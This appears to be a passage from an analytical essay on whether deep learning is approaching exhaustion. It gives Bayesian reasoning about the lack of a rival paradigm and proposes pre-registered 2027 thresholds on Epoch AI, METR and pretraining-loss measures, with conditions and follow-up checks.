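Under these conditions, the absence of a rival is only weak evidence against exhaustion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good rival would be visible 30% of the time if deep learning were exhausted and 10% of the time if it were not. Failing to see one then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, which lowers a 20% chance of exhaustion to 16%. If research were spread widely enough to raise the 30% to 80%, with the 10% unchanged, failing to see a rival would lower the chance to about 5%.

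### Observations to register now

An analyst who thinks deep learning is nearly exhausted can make the claim testable by writing down thresholds and dates before the results arrive. The table lists suggested thresholds for calendar year 2027. The middle column extends current trends.

| Measure | If the trend continues in 2027 | Would count towards exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch AI's index | Rises 14 points | Rises less than 3 points |
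| Best scores of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google separately | Each keeps rising | Each rises less than 3 points, and all stall at similar levels |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Grows about 10-fold | Less than doubles |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss on its code sample | Falls by 0.04 to 0.16 | Falls less than 0.02, despite a successful run with ten times the compute |
| METR's task of designing AI tests | Not known | Researchers still find no design useful |

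These results should count only if effort keeps growing. A reasonable condition is that the compute used in the largest training runs at least doubles during the year and that the companies do not cut their research budgets. If investors withdraw and progress slows, the test is void, because we would expect a slowdown whether or not the paradigm was near exhaustion.

The time-horizon threshold should also require METR to have enough long tasks on which the best models often fail. Otherwise, a flat result would reflect a shortage of hard tasks. METR has already warned that its estimates become more sensitive to analysis choices as models complete most of a task set. Epoch AI should rescore old and new models with the same version of its index, because revisions can move scores by a point or more.

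An intermediate rise of about 6 points in the index would support Popst's view that reasoning gave progress a temporary boost. It would be evidence against a growing feedback loop, but would not suggest exhaustion.

An earlier check is also possible on 1 January 2027, when Epoch AI's trend line reaches 170 and 90% of record-setting models released around then should score between 166.2 and 176.4. If the best score is still below 166.2 on that date, progress has fallen behind the trend, though the reason could be a long wait for the next model. That explanation would be much weaker by 1 April, because the longest wait between records from September 2024 to June 2026 was 104 days.

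The first two rows of the table overlap because the best overall score will probably come from one of the three companies, so an analyst should choose one combined factor for both rows in advance. The last row mainly concerns judgement and should not count against deep learning as a whole unless the other measures also stall.

One bad year would not be enough to show a late S-curve, since OpenAI's pretraining loss recovered after a much longer flat stretch. If most of the thresholds are met at the end of 2027, the companies will name causes for the slowdown, such as a chip shortage or a failed training run. The analyst should record those causes and check again on 31 December 2028. If the companies have removed them by then and kept increasing their effort, but still gained less than 3 points in the second year, it would be hard to argue that the slowdown was temporary.
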